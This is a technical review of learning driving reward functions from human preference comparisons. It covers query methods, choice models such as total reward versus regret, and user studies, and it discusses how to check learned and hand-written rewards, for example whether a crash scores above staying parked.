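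In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) later combined batches with information gain, using a statistical tool called a determinantal point process to choose questions that are both informative and varied. They point out that several people can answer a batch at once if they have similar preferences. That assumption is reasonable for avoiding collisions, but pooling people's answers about following distance would average away the differences that a personalized car is supposed to learn.

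### Sliders in place of a forced choice

A choice between two drives provides at most one bit of information. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaced the choice with a slider that runs from a strong preference for one drive to a strong preference for the other.

Suppose the computer already has the right weights for closeness and braking in the truck example, and the person never makes a mistake. If the person chooses following, the weight on progress must be below 1.25. If they instead move the slider a fifth of the way towards following, and the end of the slider stands for a reward difference of 0.5, the difference is 0.1 and the weight on progress must be exactly 1.

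People vary as much in how they use a slider as in how they use a rating scale. The method therefore estimates each person's scale along with the weights, and allows for random error in where they put the slider.

Wilde and colleagues simulated 71 sets of driving preferences, each with four different ways of using the slider. After 20 questions chosen by information gain, alignment averaged 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with a choice that included "about equal". The resulting driving differed much less. Measured by the simulated user's own reward, it reached 97% of the best possible with the choice and 100% with the slider. So here the weights could be fairly inaccurate while the driving was nearly right, the reverse of the truck example.

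In two experiments, 18 and 14 real people used the slider to teach a robot arm to serve drinks. The rewards learned from sliders predicted further slider answers better than those learned from choices (p < .001). But the participants didn't rate the resulting movements as a significantly better fit to their preferences, and they found choices easier than sliders (p < .01). Their slider positions were also much noisier than those in the main simulation. On a slider from −1 to 1, Wilde and colleagues used an error of 0.35 for real people and 0.1 for simulated users. The driving results may therefore overstate the benefit of a slider.

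### When the features leave something out

All these methods learn weights for features that a designer has chosen. If a person's answers depend on something else, the computer will attribute that effect to the chosen features.

Suppose the designer leaves out hardest braking, and a passenger's true weights are 1.1 for progress, −1 for closeness and −0.5 for braking. In the truck scene, overtaking gains 0.44 for progress but loses 0.40 for closeness and 0.10 for braking, so the passenger usually prefers to follow. Without the braking feature, the passenger's choices look like those of someone whose weight on progress is below 1. On a road where overtaking takes no extra braking, the passenger would want to pass the truck, but a car with the learned reward would stay behind it.

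Sadigh ran into a version of this problem when her method learned very similar weights for most of the people who tested it. She attributes this to the limits of the features and the simulator. Other researchers have tried asking people which features matter, or learning the features as well as the weights.

Even when the list of features is complete, people may not pay attention to all of them. A viewer watching the gap to the truck may not notice how far the car gets. If this person considers only closeness and braking, they will prefer following 92% of the time whether their weight on progress is 1 or 2. Their answer is then no evidence about that weight, but the standard update would still raise the probability of the lower weight from 0.50 to 0.77.

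Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, deal with this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient, which is 0 if the person ignores the feature. They worked with robot arms that carry things such as coffee and kitchen utensils. The robot first looks for features it learned badly from people's demonstrations. It then asks about those features and tells the person to focus on them. In simulations with few questions, starting from this diagnosis improved results by up to 30.8% over the standard method. In a user study, starting from the diagnosis and telling people what to focus on both helped.

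Such instructions could also distort the answers used to learn a driving reward. A person told to watch the braking may object to braking they would never have noticed as a passenger. The learned weight on braking would then be right for attentive viewers but too high for a passenger reading a book.

### What mistakes reveal

People's mistakes are useful under the choice formula, because it links the strength of a preference to how consistently people express it. Someone who never made a mistake would show only whether their weight on progress is above or below 1.25, however often they saw the truck scene. When people do make mistakes, an even split between their choices suggests a weight close to 1.25, and a lopsided split suggests a weight farther away.

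This works only if mistakes depend solely on the difference in reward. But a pair of drives can also be hard to compare because they are long, several features differ at once, or the viewer is tired. Bıyık and colleagues tried penalizing questions in which no single feature stands out, because such questions may be harder to interpret. The penalty changes which questions people are asked, but the formula still treats a tired person's inconsistency as a sign of weak preferences.

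The assumed β matters for the same reason. If people's true β is 1, the chance of "following" in the truck example is 0.52 under one set of weights and 0.43 under the other. One answer of "following" should then raise the probability of the first set from 0.5 to only 0.55. With an assumed β of 5, the same answer raises it to 0.77, and the computer's estimates will soon be far too confident.

Bayes' rule in this form also assumes that a person's mistakes are independent. If the person sees the same truck scene twice and prefers following both times, the probability rises from 0.77 to 0.92. But someone who misjudged the gap the first time will probably misjudge it again, so the second answer should raise the probability by less.

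### When wants change

The standard update weights an answer from last month the same as one from today. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same kind of update to adjust a car's driving to a passenger, and explicitly assumes that the passenger's preferences stay the same during each experiment. It assumes the passenger prefers the drive with the higher average emotion score, rather than asking them. So far the emotion scores have come from simulated passengers, so the experiments don't show whether real feelings track preferences this closely.

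Some people, like two of the Delft passengers, want more relaxed driving on holiday than when running late. If such a person answers the truck question many times, half the time with a weight of 1 on progress and half with a weight of 2, they will prefer following about 40% of the time. The formula fits these answers best with a single weight of about 1.45. A car with that weight overtakes the truck on every trip, including the holiday. Counting older answers less would help if the person's preferences changed slowly, but not if they depended on the day's appointments. In that case, the reward needs information about the trip.

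### Total reward or regret

The choice formula also assumes that people compare the reward collected during the two clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue against this with two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip contains damage, so its total reward is lower, but most people would presumably prefer it.

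Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. If V is the highest total reward obtainable from a situation onwards, and chance plays no part, then

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

A clip in which the car makes only the best decisions has a regret of 0. The chance that a person prefers A to B follows the same formula as before, with each clip's total reward replaced by its negated regret.

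The two theories can predict opposite preferences in the truck example. Suppose a person puts a weight of 2 on progress, so that overtaking is worth 1.25 in all and following 0.95. The clips stop when the overtaking car is level with the truck and the passing lane is about to end. The overtaking car has come close to the truck and gained little, so it has collected 0.30, with 0.95 still to come. The following car has collected 0.50 and can expect another 0.45. If people compare totals so far, this person will prefer following 73% of the time. If they compare regret, which is 0 for overtaking and 0.30 for following, this person will prefer overtaking 82% of the time. A reward learned from that preference on the assumption that people compare totals would overstate the person's desire for progress or tolerance for close passing.

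Starting the clips in the same situation, as Sadigh and colleagues do, doesn't remove this problem, because the cars can still end up in very different situations. The two theories make the same prediction if the clips also run until the end of the trip, again provided that chance plays no part.

Knox and colleagues also proved that when people compare clips by total reward, even unlimited answers can fail to determine the best driving. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length. But if the constant is large enough, a car earns the highest total by never arriving. Comparisons by regret don't have this problem, because a change in the best driving also changes how far each clip falls short of it.

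If people compare total rewards without making mistakes, their answers also can't show how much risk they would accept. They will rank overtaking successfully above following the car ahead, and following above overtaking and crashing, whether the chance of a crash is one in ten or one in a billion. Their answers would depend on the risk if they judged the decision to overtake instead of its outcome.

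To find out which theory describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online participants a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid, earning and losing money. They kept 1,812 answers from 50 people who had understood the game. Regret predicted these answers better than total reward did, but neither predicted them well. The error was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for the answers people gave.

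The choice of theory mattered most when there were few answers. With sets of roughly 20 to 90 answers, the rewards learned by assuming regret led to near-optimal play more often than those learned by assuming total reward. With about 180 or more, the rewards learned under either theory always did. The comparison favored total reward, because the researchers had collected some of the answers solely to improve its results. Without those answers, assuming total reward led to play worse than random moves. However, regret assumes that people can recognize good decisions, and bad ones are easier to spot on a small grid than in traffic.

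Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried instead to change how people answer. In similar games, they showed some participants the total reward or regret of each clip, trained others to work it out, and gave others a differently worded question. Both showing the numbers and training people brought their answers closer to the intended theory. Rewording the question had significant effects only in some cases. Training in one game carried over to another for total reward but not for regret, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate.

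Making people's answers fit the formula better didn't always improve the learned reward. Participants trained to compare total rewards gave answers that matched the totals more closely, but the rewards learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly. In the experiment with two games, untrained participants' answers already fitted regret better than trained participants' answers fitted total reward. A designer who wants to keep the simpler total-reward formula could therefore choose the clips more carefully instead of training people to answer differently. If both clips run until the truck is well behind or the chance to pass it has gone, they will show most of what matters to the viewer.

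## Asking users to judge what a learned reward produces

After the last comparison, the computer has weights that fit the person's answers, but researchers still have to find out whether the person would want a car that drives according to them. With a simulated user, they can compare the learned weights with the true ones. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) gives a way to measure the distance between two rewards without any driving. But as *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out, engineers need reward learning precisely when they can't write down the true reward, so with a real passenger they have no true reward to compare the learned one with.

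Researchers test the learned reward by asking the person for more judgements. They can use the reward to predict the person's answers to new comparisons and count the correct predictions. They can also compute the best trajectory under the learned weights and ask the person to rate it, usually alongside the best trajectories under altered or random weights. To compare two learning methods, they can ask the person to choose between the trajectories that the two learned rewards rank highest. Predicting answers tests how the reward ranks all sorts of trajectories, including poor ones, while ratings and choices test only the top-ranked trajectory, which the car would drive.

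### Predicting new answers

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) used prediction to test whether a reward needs features beyond those its designer thought of. They started with four hand-written features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding the other car. They added a fifth, which a small neural network calculated from the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to the other car. Training adjusted the network and the feature weights so that the trajectories a person picked got higher total rewards than the ones they rejected.

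Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons, which the computer chose based on their earlier answers. Seventy of these trained the networks, and the other 30 were used to pick the best five of 40 training runs for each person. Everyone then answered the same 75 new comparisons, which were used for testing.

The learned feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception, user 3, was already the most predictable driver under the four hand-written features. On 75 questions, a gain of 2% is one or two more correct predictions, which could be luck. But if each driver had been equally likely to gain or lose, 14 or more would have gained in only about one in 2,000 experiments.

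The test covers a limited range of driving because each trajectory was the best the computer could find for some random weights on the four hand-written features. Someone who cares about something these features don't measure, such as easing off early behind a truck, would have had few chances to show it.

Counting correct predictions also doesn't measure how strong a preference is. In the truck example, a person with a weight of 1 on progress prefers following 62% of the time if β is 5. The true weights and a reward with a weight of 0.2 on progress both predict "following", so both are right 62% of the time. Researchers can tell them apart only by scoring the predicted probabilities, because the lower weight implies that this person would prefer following 89% of the time. Wilde and colleagues scored their learned rewards this way, on ten random questions.

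The true weights predict the person's answer to this question correctly only 62% of the time because the person is inconsistent. They would give the same answer only 53% of the time if asked twice. A study that repeats some of its questions can estimate how inconsistent people are, and therefore how accurate a prediction could be. Without that estimate, an accuracy of 80% could mean a poor reward for a consistent person or a nearly perfect one for an inconsistent person.

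A reward can predict people's answers well and still lead to bad driving. Katz and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of 10,000 trajectories under each person's reward. With the learned feature, 14 of the 15 resulting drives, all except user 3's, stayed on the road and avoided collisions. A planner picks the highest-scoring trajectory it can find, so a mistake in a part of the reward that the test questions didn't cover can determine what the car does.

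Katz and colleagues found another flaw by examining the learned reward itself. For user 1, they mapped the learned feature for different positions of the other car and found the same values whether that car was in front or behind, because the network's only information about its position was the distance between the cars. The prediction scores alone would not have shown what information was missing. When they added an input that showed whether the gap along the road was growing or shrinking, the map changed and showed that this user preferred being ahead.

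Katz and colleagues also hoped that the learned feature would fit the driving to each person. With the hand-written features alone, the best trajectories were almost identical for everyone except user 13, who had picked many clips of a car reversing and whose trajectory began in reverse. With the learned feature, the trajectories varied between people. Katz and colleagues take this as support for customization, but networks trained on 15 small sets of answers would differ somewhat even if all 15 people wanted the same thing. Everyone answered the same 75 test questions, so if the trajectories differ because people's preferences do, each person's own reward should predict their answers better than the other 14 people's rewards do.

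### Rating the best trajectory

Sadigh ran a usability study to see whether people could teach a car a reasonable reward. Participants all started from the same reference distribution over the reward weights and answered ten comparisons to personalize it. They then used a seven-point scale to rate the driving produced by the learned weights, a slightly altered version and a heavily altered version. The heavily altered weights were a sanity check. The slightly altered weights were a stricter test, because a preference for the learned weights over these would suggest that no small change could improve them.

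People preferred the driving from the learned weights, but most of them ended up with very similar weights, so their ten answers may have added little to the starting distribution. The study didn't include a drive from the starting weights alone, so it can't show how much of the good result came from the answers.

Whether a change to the reward is slight also depends on the scene. In the truck example, the car stays behind the truck when the weight on progress is raised from 1 to 1.2, but overtakes when it is raised to 1.3. In many scenes, a slightly altered reward will produce the same drive as the original, so the ratings can't distinguish the two rewards.

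Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, used ratings to test a reward that can change during a drive. They suspected that people's preferences change with the traffic. For example, someone may let a pushy driver merge in front, then get annoyed and refuse to let the next one in. The reward therefore has two sets of weights, one for each mood, and a rule for how recent events on the road affect the chance of switching between them. To learn this reward, they showed people an opening scene, let them choose how the car should continue, and then asked for another choice that carried on from there.

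Ten people took part. In the rating phase, they watched an opening scene and then five continuations, and rated how much they agreed with the statement "I would like to ride this car." Two continuations came from the learned sets of weights, two from altered versions of those sets, and one from random weights. The learned weights got the highest ratings and the random ones the lowest.

But the two learned sets of weights were nearly the same. Average rewards under them differed by only 6% to 12% for each person, and the ratings didn't depend significantly on mood. People liked the driving, but the study found no clear sign of the changing preferences that the method was meant to capture. A reward with one fixed set of weights might have done equally well. Basu and colleagues suggest that the simulator was too unrealistic to make anyone angry or frustrated. They also note that most possible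 weights produce illegal driving, so the computer spent most of its questions ruling those out.

The random weights were also a weak comparison. The researchers drew them from a bell curve around the learned weights, with a standard deviation of twice the learned value. If they did this separately for each of the five features, each weight had a 31% chance of the wrong sign, and 84% of the random sets would contain at least one such weight. A car with the wrong sign on closeness would steer towards other cars. The altered weights were a better comparison because they varied only a quarter as much, and the researchers restricted the weights for staying on the road and avoiding collisions to keep the driving legal.

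### Choosing between two learned rewards

Another method designed to learn what the person wants should be a stronger baseline than random weights. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu and colleagues compared a method that learns only from a person's choices between two trajectories with one that also asks which feature was most responsible for the choice.

The computer treats this answer as evidence about the weights too. Suppose we reverse the sign of every penalty feature so that all the weights are positive. The chance that the person names feature f is then

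P(f) ∝ e^(β × weight of f × difference between the two trajectories in f)

where the difference counts as positive whichever trajectory has more of the feature. This β measures how reliably people name the right feature and can differ from the one for comparisons.

In the truck example, overtaking and following differ by 0.4 in progress, 0.4 in closeness and 0.2 in hardest braking. If β is 5 for both answers, a person with a weight of 1 on progress names closeness 45% of the time, while a person with a weight of 2 names it 12% of the time because progress matters more to them. The answer "following" alone raises the probability of the lower weight from 0.50 to 0.77, and "following, because of closeness" raises it to 0.93.

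The formula treats the choice and the reason as independent. It therefore gives someone with a weight of 1 a 45% chance of naming progress even when they prefer following, which is odd because progress is a reason to overtake. Basu and colleagues assumed independence deliberately, so that a person who makes a mistake in the comparison can still give a useful reason. They mention the alternative of allowing only reasons that fit the choice.

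Ten students answered 20 questions of each type, and could skip the question about the reason if they were unsure. The computer learned two rewards for each student, one of which used the reasons. In ten test scenes, the students then saw the best trajectory under each reward and chose the one they preferred. They chose the trajectory from the reward that used reasons 74% of the time. They also rated its trajectories significantly higher on four statements: that the car did what they wanted, that it did what they expected, that they would like to ride in it, and that it balanced safety and efficiency.

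Ten students each judged ten scenes, giving 100 choices. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 65% to 82%. Choices by the same student aren't independent, so the interval should be wider, but the result is probably not due to chance.

It is less clear why the new method did better. Twenty questions with reasons can give 40 answers, so a fairer test might have given the ordinary method more than 20 comparisons. The new method's comparisons may also have been easier. In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated people's β for comparisons at 1.6 with the ordinary method and 5.65 with the new one. At those values, a choice that people get right 75% of the time with the ordinary method would be right 98% of the time with the new one. The difference may be because the new method picks pairs of trajectories that differ in only a few features, or because thinking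 about reasons makes people more careful. Most participants said that the extra question helped them compare.

If a learned reward is exactly right, its best trajectory must be at least as good as any rival's in every scene. Each of the 26% of choices that went the other way therefore means that the reward was wrong, that the computer had failed to find its best trajectory, or that the student made a mistake or saw little difference. These explanations can't be separated using the percentage alone, though repeating some of the scenes would have given an estimate of the students' mistakes.

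### Comparing the driving with what people asked for

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) asked people how they wanted a car to drive, then measured whether it drove that way. Their 22 online participants named a preferred lane and a preferred speed between 20 and 30 metres per second, and said which mattered more. A simulated car then drove along a crowded highway, and participants were sometimes asked which of two actions it should take, such as slowing down behind another car or moving right to overtake it.

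The study compared three methods of deciding when to ask the participant a question and what to ask. The new method asked when the predicted benefit of the answer to the drive was large enough. The second asked when the estimated value of the computer's best action was uncertain, and the third asked at random times. Each participant took five drives with each method, in random order and without knowing which method was in use. The speed figures include only participants who cared more about speed, and the lane figures include only those who cared more about the lane.

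| When the car asked | Drove as the person wanted (out of 7) | Average difference from preferred speed | Time in preferred lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the answer would help enough | 5.36 | 7.9% | 56% |
| When it was unsure | 4.73 | 14.7% | 51% |
| At random times | 4.32 | 11.3% | 47% |

The new method did best in every column, but its lead in the ratings over the method that asked when unsure was not significant. The other two methods ranked in a different order on ratings than on speed. That could easily be chance in a study of this size, but people can like a drive more even when it gives them less of what they asked for.

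Even with the best method, the car was in the preferred lane only 56% of the time for people who cared most about their lane. No one could have learned this from a rating of 5.36. On a crowded highway, the car may not have been able to do better. The preferences people state beforehand can also differ from what they want once they see the traffic. Myers and colleagues had told participants to express consistent preferences, so some may have answered the car's questions to match what they had said earlier rather than what they now wanted.

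### Why a liked trajectory can come from the wrong reward

People in these studies mostly liked the driving that the learned rewards produced. Their judgements are good evidence about those trajectories in those scenes, but a car will use its reward in many other scenes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses which differences between rewards can't be identified from people's comparisons and demonstrations. Some of these differences lead to different driving when the scene changes.

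Suppose a person's true weights for progress, closeness and hardest braking are (1, −1, −0.5), and the learned weights are (1, −0.25, −2). The learned reward penalises closeness a quarter as much as it should, and braking four times as much. The researchers test it in the truck scene and in a scene where the car merges onto a motorway. Later, the car meets a cyclist on a narrow road.

| Scene | Trajectory | Progress | Closeness | Hardest braking | True total | Learned total |
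|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | Overtake | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Truck | Follow | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Merging | Go ahead | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Merging | Drop back | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cyclist | Squeeze past | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Cyclist | Brake and wait | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.50 | −0.025 |

In the two test scenes, the hardest braking is always half the closeness, so the learned and true rewards give each trajectory the same total. The learned reward therefore passes all three checks. It predicts the person's answers with exactly the same probabilities as the true weights, its best trajectory is the one the person likes most, and no rival can beat it. But when the car meets the cyclist, the learned reward makes it squeeze past, while the person wants it to brake and wait. Adding participants to the test wouldn't reveal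 this error.

To find such gaps, researchers can compare the two sets of weights before they recruit anyone. The sets imply equally strong preferences in a scene whenever the differences in weights, multiplied by the differences in features, add up to zero. Here, that means

−0.75 × (difference in closeness) + 1.5 × (difference in braking) = 0

A scene in which braking and closeness don't rise together breaks this equation and can expose the mistake.

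The planner can change as well as the scenes. People judge a trajectory that one planner found, and a better planner might find one that the same reward ranks higher but that people would hate. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates a related problem in simple simulated tasks. Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the policy they trained alongside it, but McKinney and colleagues found that some rewards that look fine by this standard fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. So if a manufacturer keeps a reward but replaces the planner, it can't assume that people will still like the driving.

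Users' judgements can also miss a learned reward's errors when the same kind of judgement trained it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of training AI systems on human judgements, notes that researchers use human approval both to train and to evaluate such rewards, so failures in one tend to come with failures in the other. Suppose people who watch clips underrate the discomfort of hard braking because they can't feel it. Their comparisons will teach the car that hard braking matters little, and they will then approve when they see the car brake hard on the screen. A larger study with the same clips would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong weight for braking.

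The driving studies here all used simulations, which is a serious weakness. People who agree that "I would like to ride this car" after watching a clip are predicting what a ride would be like. Some of these predictions may be good, especially about staying in lane. They are probably worse for hard braking and other features about which passengers and viewers have different information, including those a driving reward most needs to get right.

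### What a stronger study would include

Some improvements take little extra work. After the learning phase, researchers still have many plausible sets of weights, and they can choose test scenes in which these sets lead to different driving. In the example, this would mean adding the cyclist. Researchers can also repeat some questions to measure how consistently people answer, and use a second planner to find the best trajectories.

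To show that a reward fits one person, researchers should compare it with the starting weights, the average weights of all participants and the weights learned for someone else, because beating random weights shows only that the car learned to drive acceptably. These comparisons will need more data than most of the studies above collected, since the differences are likely to be small. If people prefer their own reward to the average one 60% of the time, researchers would need about 190 independent choices for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from a coin toss.

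Some of the judgements should also come from passengers. Participants could compare clips on a screen and later ride in a simulator with a moving cabin, or in a real car on a test track, without knowing which weights the vehicle was using. If their ratings of the rides don't match their ratings of the clips, the clips left something out, and researchers can start looking for it among the features that differ most between the disputed rides.

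Researchers can also give participants a known goal. *CRED* (2026) did this in a user study with robots on tabletop and navigation tasks, where participants were told about trade-offs, for example that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy there. The researchers could then compare the learned rewards with a defined true reward, as in a simulation, but with answers and mistakes from real people. In a driving version, researchers could ask participants to choose for a passenger who is in a hurry but easily carsick. If the method can't recover that passenger's weights, researchers have little reason to trust it to recover the participants' own. Success still wouldn't show what the participants themselves want, because people can follow an instruction about carsickness without ever having felt it.

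## Testing a reward function by the preferences it implies

A reward function assigns a total reward to any trajectory, including those nobody would agree to ride, such as a trip that ends in a crash. Researchers can therefore check how it ranks trajectories before any car uses it to drive. They can also test situations that never come up when users rate a car's best trajectory.

Knox and colleagues describe eight checks of this kind in their review of published driving rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four has a flaw, while failing any of the other four is a warning to look more closely. The review covers 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examines ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully specified the problem its software was solving, so Knox and colleagues got the missing details of the other nine from the researchers who wrote them.

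### A crash or a parked car

The simplest check compares how a reward function R ranks trajectories with how people rank them. If people agree that trajectory A is better than trajectory B, then R(A) must be greater than R(B). One pair in the wrong order is enough to show a flaw, and the more strongly people prefer A, the more serious the flaw is.

Knox and colleagues compared two trajectories. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked, which almost everyone would prefer. They could estimate the total reward for both trajectories under nine of the ten reward functions (in the tenth task, a crash seems to have been impossible). Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. The table shows three of those seven and the two that gave the parked car the higher total.

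| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival | Crash ranked below parking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | No |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | No |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 | No |
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | Yes |

The CARLA reward gives one point for each metre of progress and subtracts only 0.00002 for a total wreck, so the points for completing half of a 1 km trip far outweigh the penalty for crashing. In the third row, the parked car loses points every second for not driving at the desired speed, so almost anything scores better than standing still. For the crash in the last row, Knox and colleagues give −515.71, but this omits the speed penalty. The table's figure of −2,342 follows from the reward's formula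 and is consistent with the result they report.

All these totals are estimates, because Knox and colleagues often had to assume a trip length and a speed. One of the seven failures also comes from a racing video game, where road safety was not the aim. But in the CARLA case, the crash penalty would have to be 25 million times as large to cancel the reward for progress, so that reward function would fail under any reasonable assumptions.

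### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank a certain crash below parking and still accept a high chance of one. To measure this, Knox and colleagues compare parking with a gamble, a trip that succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which the gamble's average total equals the total for parking:

R(parked) = p × R(success) + (1 − p) × R(crash)

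Solving for p gives

p = (R(parked) − R(crash)) / (R(success) − R(crash))

Suppose a successful trip scores 100, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. The break-even chance of success, p, is then 50/150, or one in three. The reward favours setting out whenever the chance of success is higher than that.

A crash rate per kilometre is easier to compare with human driving. For every crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash, so

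distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + ½) × trip length

If the probability of a successful trip, p, is one third, there is one successful trip for every two crashes. If a full trip is 10 km and each crash happens halfway, the car drives 20 km for every two crashes, or 10 km per crash.

The two rewards that passed the first check do badly on this one. The intersection reward has an indifference point of 0.83, which means a crash every 0.11 km on its very short route. The crowd-driving reward has one of 0.96, or a crash every 1.02 km. Under the other seven rewards, even a certain crash scores higher than staying parked.

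For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk teenage drivers. They multiplied the rate for American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of the added risk from being over the legal alcohol limit. A driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as that would be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, which makes people look safer than they are, but unreported bumps are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

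The result for the crowd-driving reward depends more than Knox and colleagues suggest on their assumption that a parked car's episode lasts the full 120 seconds. Every trajectory in that row has a negative total, and parking scores below arrival only because of this assumption. For a highway reward, they assumed instead that a car could decline the trip and score 0. Under that assumption, the crowd-driving reward would always score declining above driving, however safe the car was.

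An indifference point also doesn't predict how often a car will crash. With the values of 100, −50 and 0, a safe arrival is still the best outcome, so a car that can arrive safely without losing time will do so. But it may accept some risk of a crash if driving safely takes longer. Suppose a slower, safe way of driving reduces the total for a safe arrival to 99. A faster way with a crash probability of q has an average total of 100 − 150q, which is higher than 99 whenever q is below 1 in 150. The car would then accept a 1 in 200 chance of a crash to avoid a delay that lowers its total by one point.

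A designer can use the same algebra to work out how large the penalty should be. When parking is worth 0, the ratio p/(1 − p) is the crash penalty divided by the value of success. To keep a car parked unless it can drive 100,000 km per crash on 10 km trips, the penalty has to be about 10,000 times the value of success, or a million points when success is worth 100. The crash rate at which driving beats parking also depends on trip length. With a fixed 100 points for arriving and 50 off for a crash, the reward makes driving worthwhile at one crash per kilometre on 1 km trips, but only at one per 100 km on 100 km trips.

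### Penalties that stop a car from learning

In reinforcement learning, a crash penalty of a million points can stop a policy from learning to drive. Early in training, a policy might crash on half its trips. With a penalty of 50, driving still earns 25 points per trip on average, so the policy keeps driving and improves. With a penalty of a million, driving loses about 500,000 points per trip on average, so the policy learns to stay parked. That is the right choice given how badly it drives, but it then gets no practice.

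Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty in stages until it reaches its true value. Once the policy succeeds on 99 trips out of 100, for instance, any penalty below 9,900 leaves driving worthwhile. Designers would write down the true reward separately from the start and use the milder penalties only temporarily, to help the policy learn.

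This reply is convincing as an argument about what the reward should be, because whether a car should be on the road doesn't depend on how well its software drove in its first week of training. As a training method, it was only a proposal, and Knox and colleagues leave demonstrating it to future work. The objection is much weaker for a planner that searches for the best trajectory under a finished reward, because such a planner doesn't have to crash to learn.

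### Missing features and loopholes

A reward function that includes progress but not the passenger's experience puts no limit on how hard the car accelerates and brakes. Features can also overlap. For example, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count the same dent, which makes the total penalty for a dent harder to see.

Even a sensible-looking feature can fail a preference test. Knox and colleagues consider measuring progress as the share of the route completed. Under this measure, a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway scores 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service for their own commutes. Changing the weight on progress can't fix this, because the feature gives both services the same value.

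A loophole is undesirable driving that earns a high total reward, such as circling to collect the progress reward repeatedly. To find one, a designer can take a trajectory with the unwanted behaviour, edit that behaviour out and compare the two totals. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards, perhaps because the designers had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until such behaviour disappeared.

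A subtler problem is rewarding a way of driving instead of its results, which Knox and colleagues found in 13 of the 19 publications. One reward gave 0.5 points for each overtaking manoeuvre, so in the truck scene it adds points for passing whatever the passenger wants. Another penalised every lane change, even one that takes the car away from an erratic driver. They also list a reward for keeping farther from other vehicles, but this one is harder to classify, because a large gap is itself part of a comfortable ride for passengers such as those in Delft.

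Rewards of this type are still used. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of work in the CARLA simulator, lists a small bonus for each time step without a collision. A parked car would receive this bonus at every step, so at 0.01 points per tenth of a second it would earn 60 points in ten minutes.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) tries to prevent such faults by choosing the features before the weights. The method turns a written description of the task into basic objectives, finds measurable outcomes for them and keeps a small set. It then fits the weights by asking people for preferences. This should reduce overlap, but the method can still miss an objective that the description leaves out.

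Checking a reward by hand takes time and imagination. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from the eight checks, and considered it impractical to search manually for every way a reward might encourage bad behaviour. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of the work. The designer writes rules, such as that the comfort reward must fall when acceleration or turning exceeds 80% of its maximum, or that no part of the reward may rise once the situation is unsafe. A program then searches a simplified model of the car and its reward for cases that break a rule. The designer sees these cases before training begins, but still has to think of the rules.

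### The same checks on a learned reward

The checks work on any reward that can score a whole trip, including rewards learned from people's answers. In the cyclist example, a person's true weights for progress, closeness and hardest braking were (1, −1, −0.5), and the learned weights were (1, −0.25, −2). The learned reward passed every test by user judgements in the truck and merging scenes. Suppose the car crashes halfway without braking, which gives 0.5 for progress, 1 for closeness and 0 for braking, while parking gives 0 for all three. The learned weights score the crash at 0.25, above parking at 0, but the true weights score it at −0.5, below parking.

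This crash totals 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 under the true weights, which is below parking, but 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 under the learned weights, which is above parking. The crash test therefore reveals the error using only simple arithmetic.

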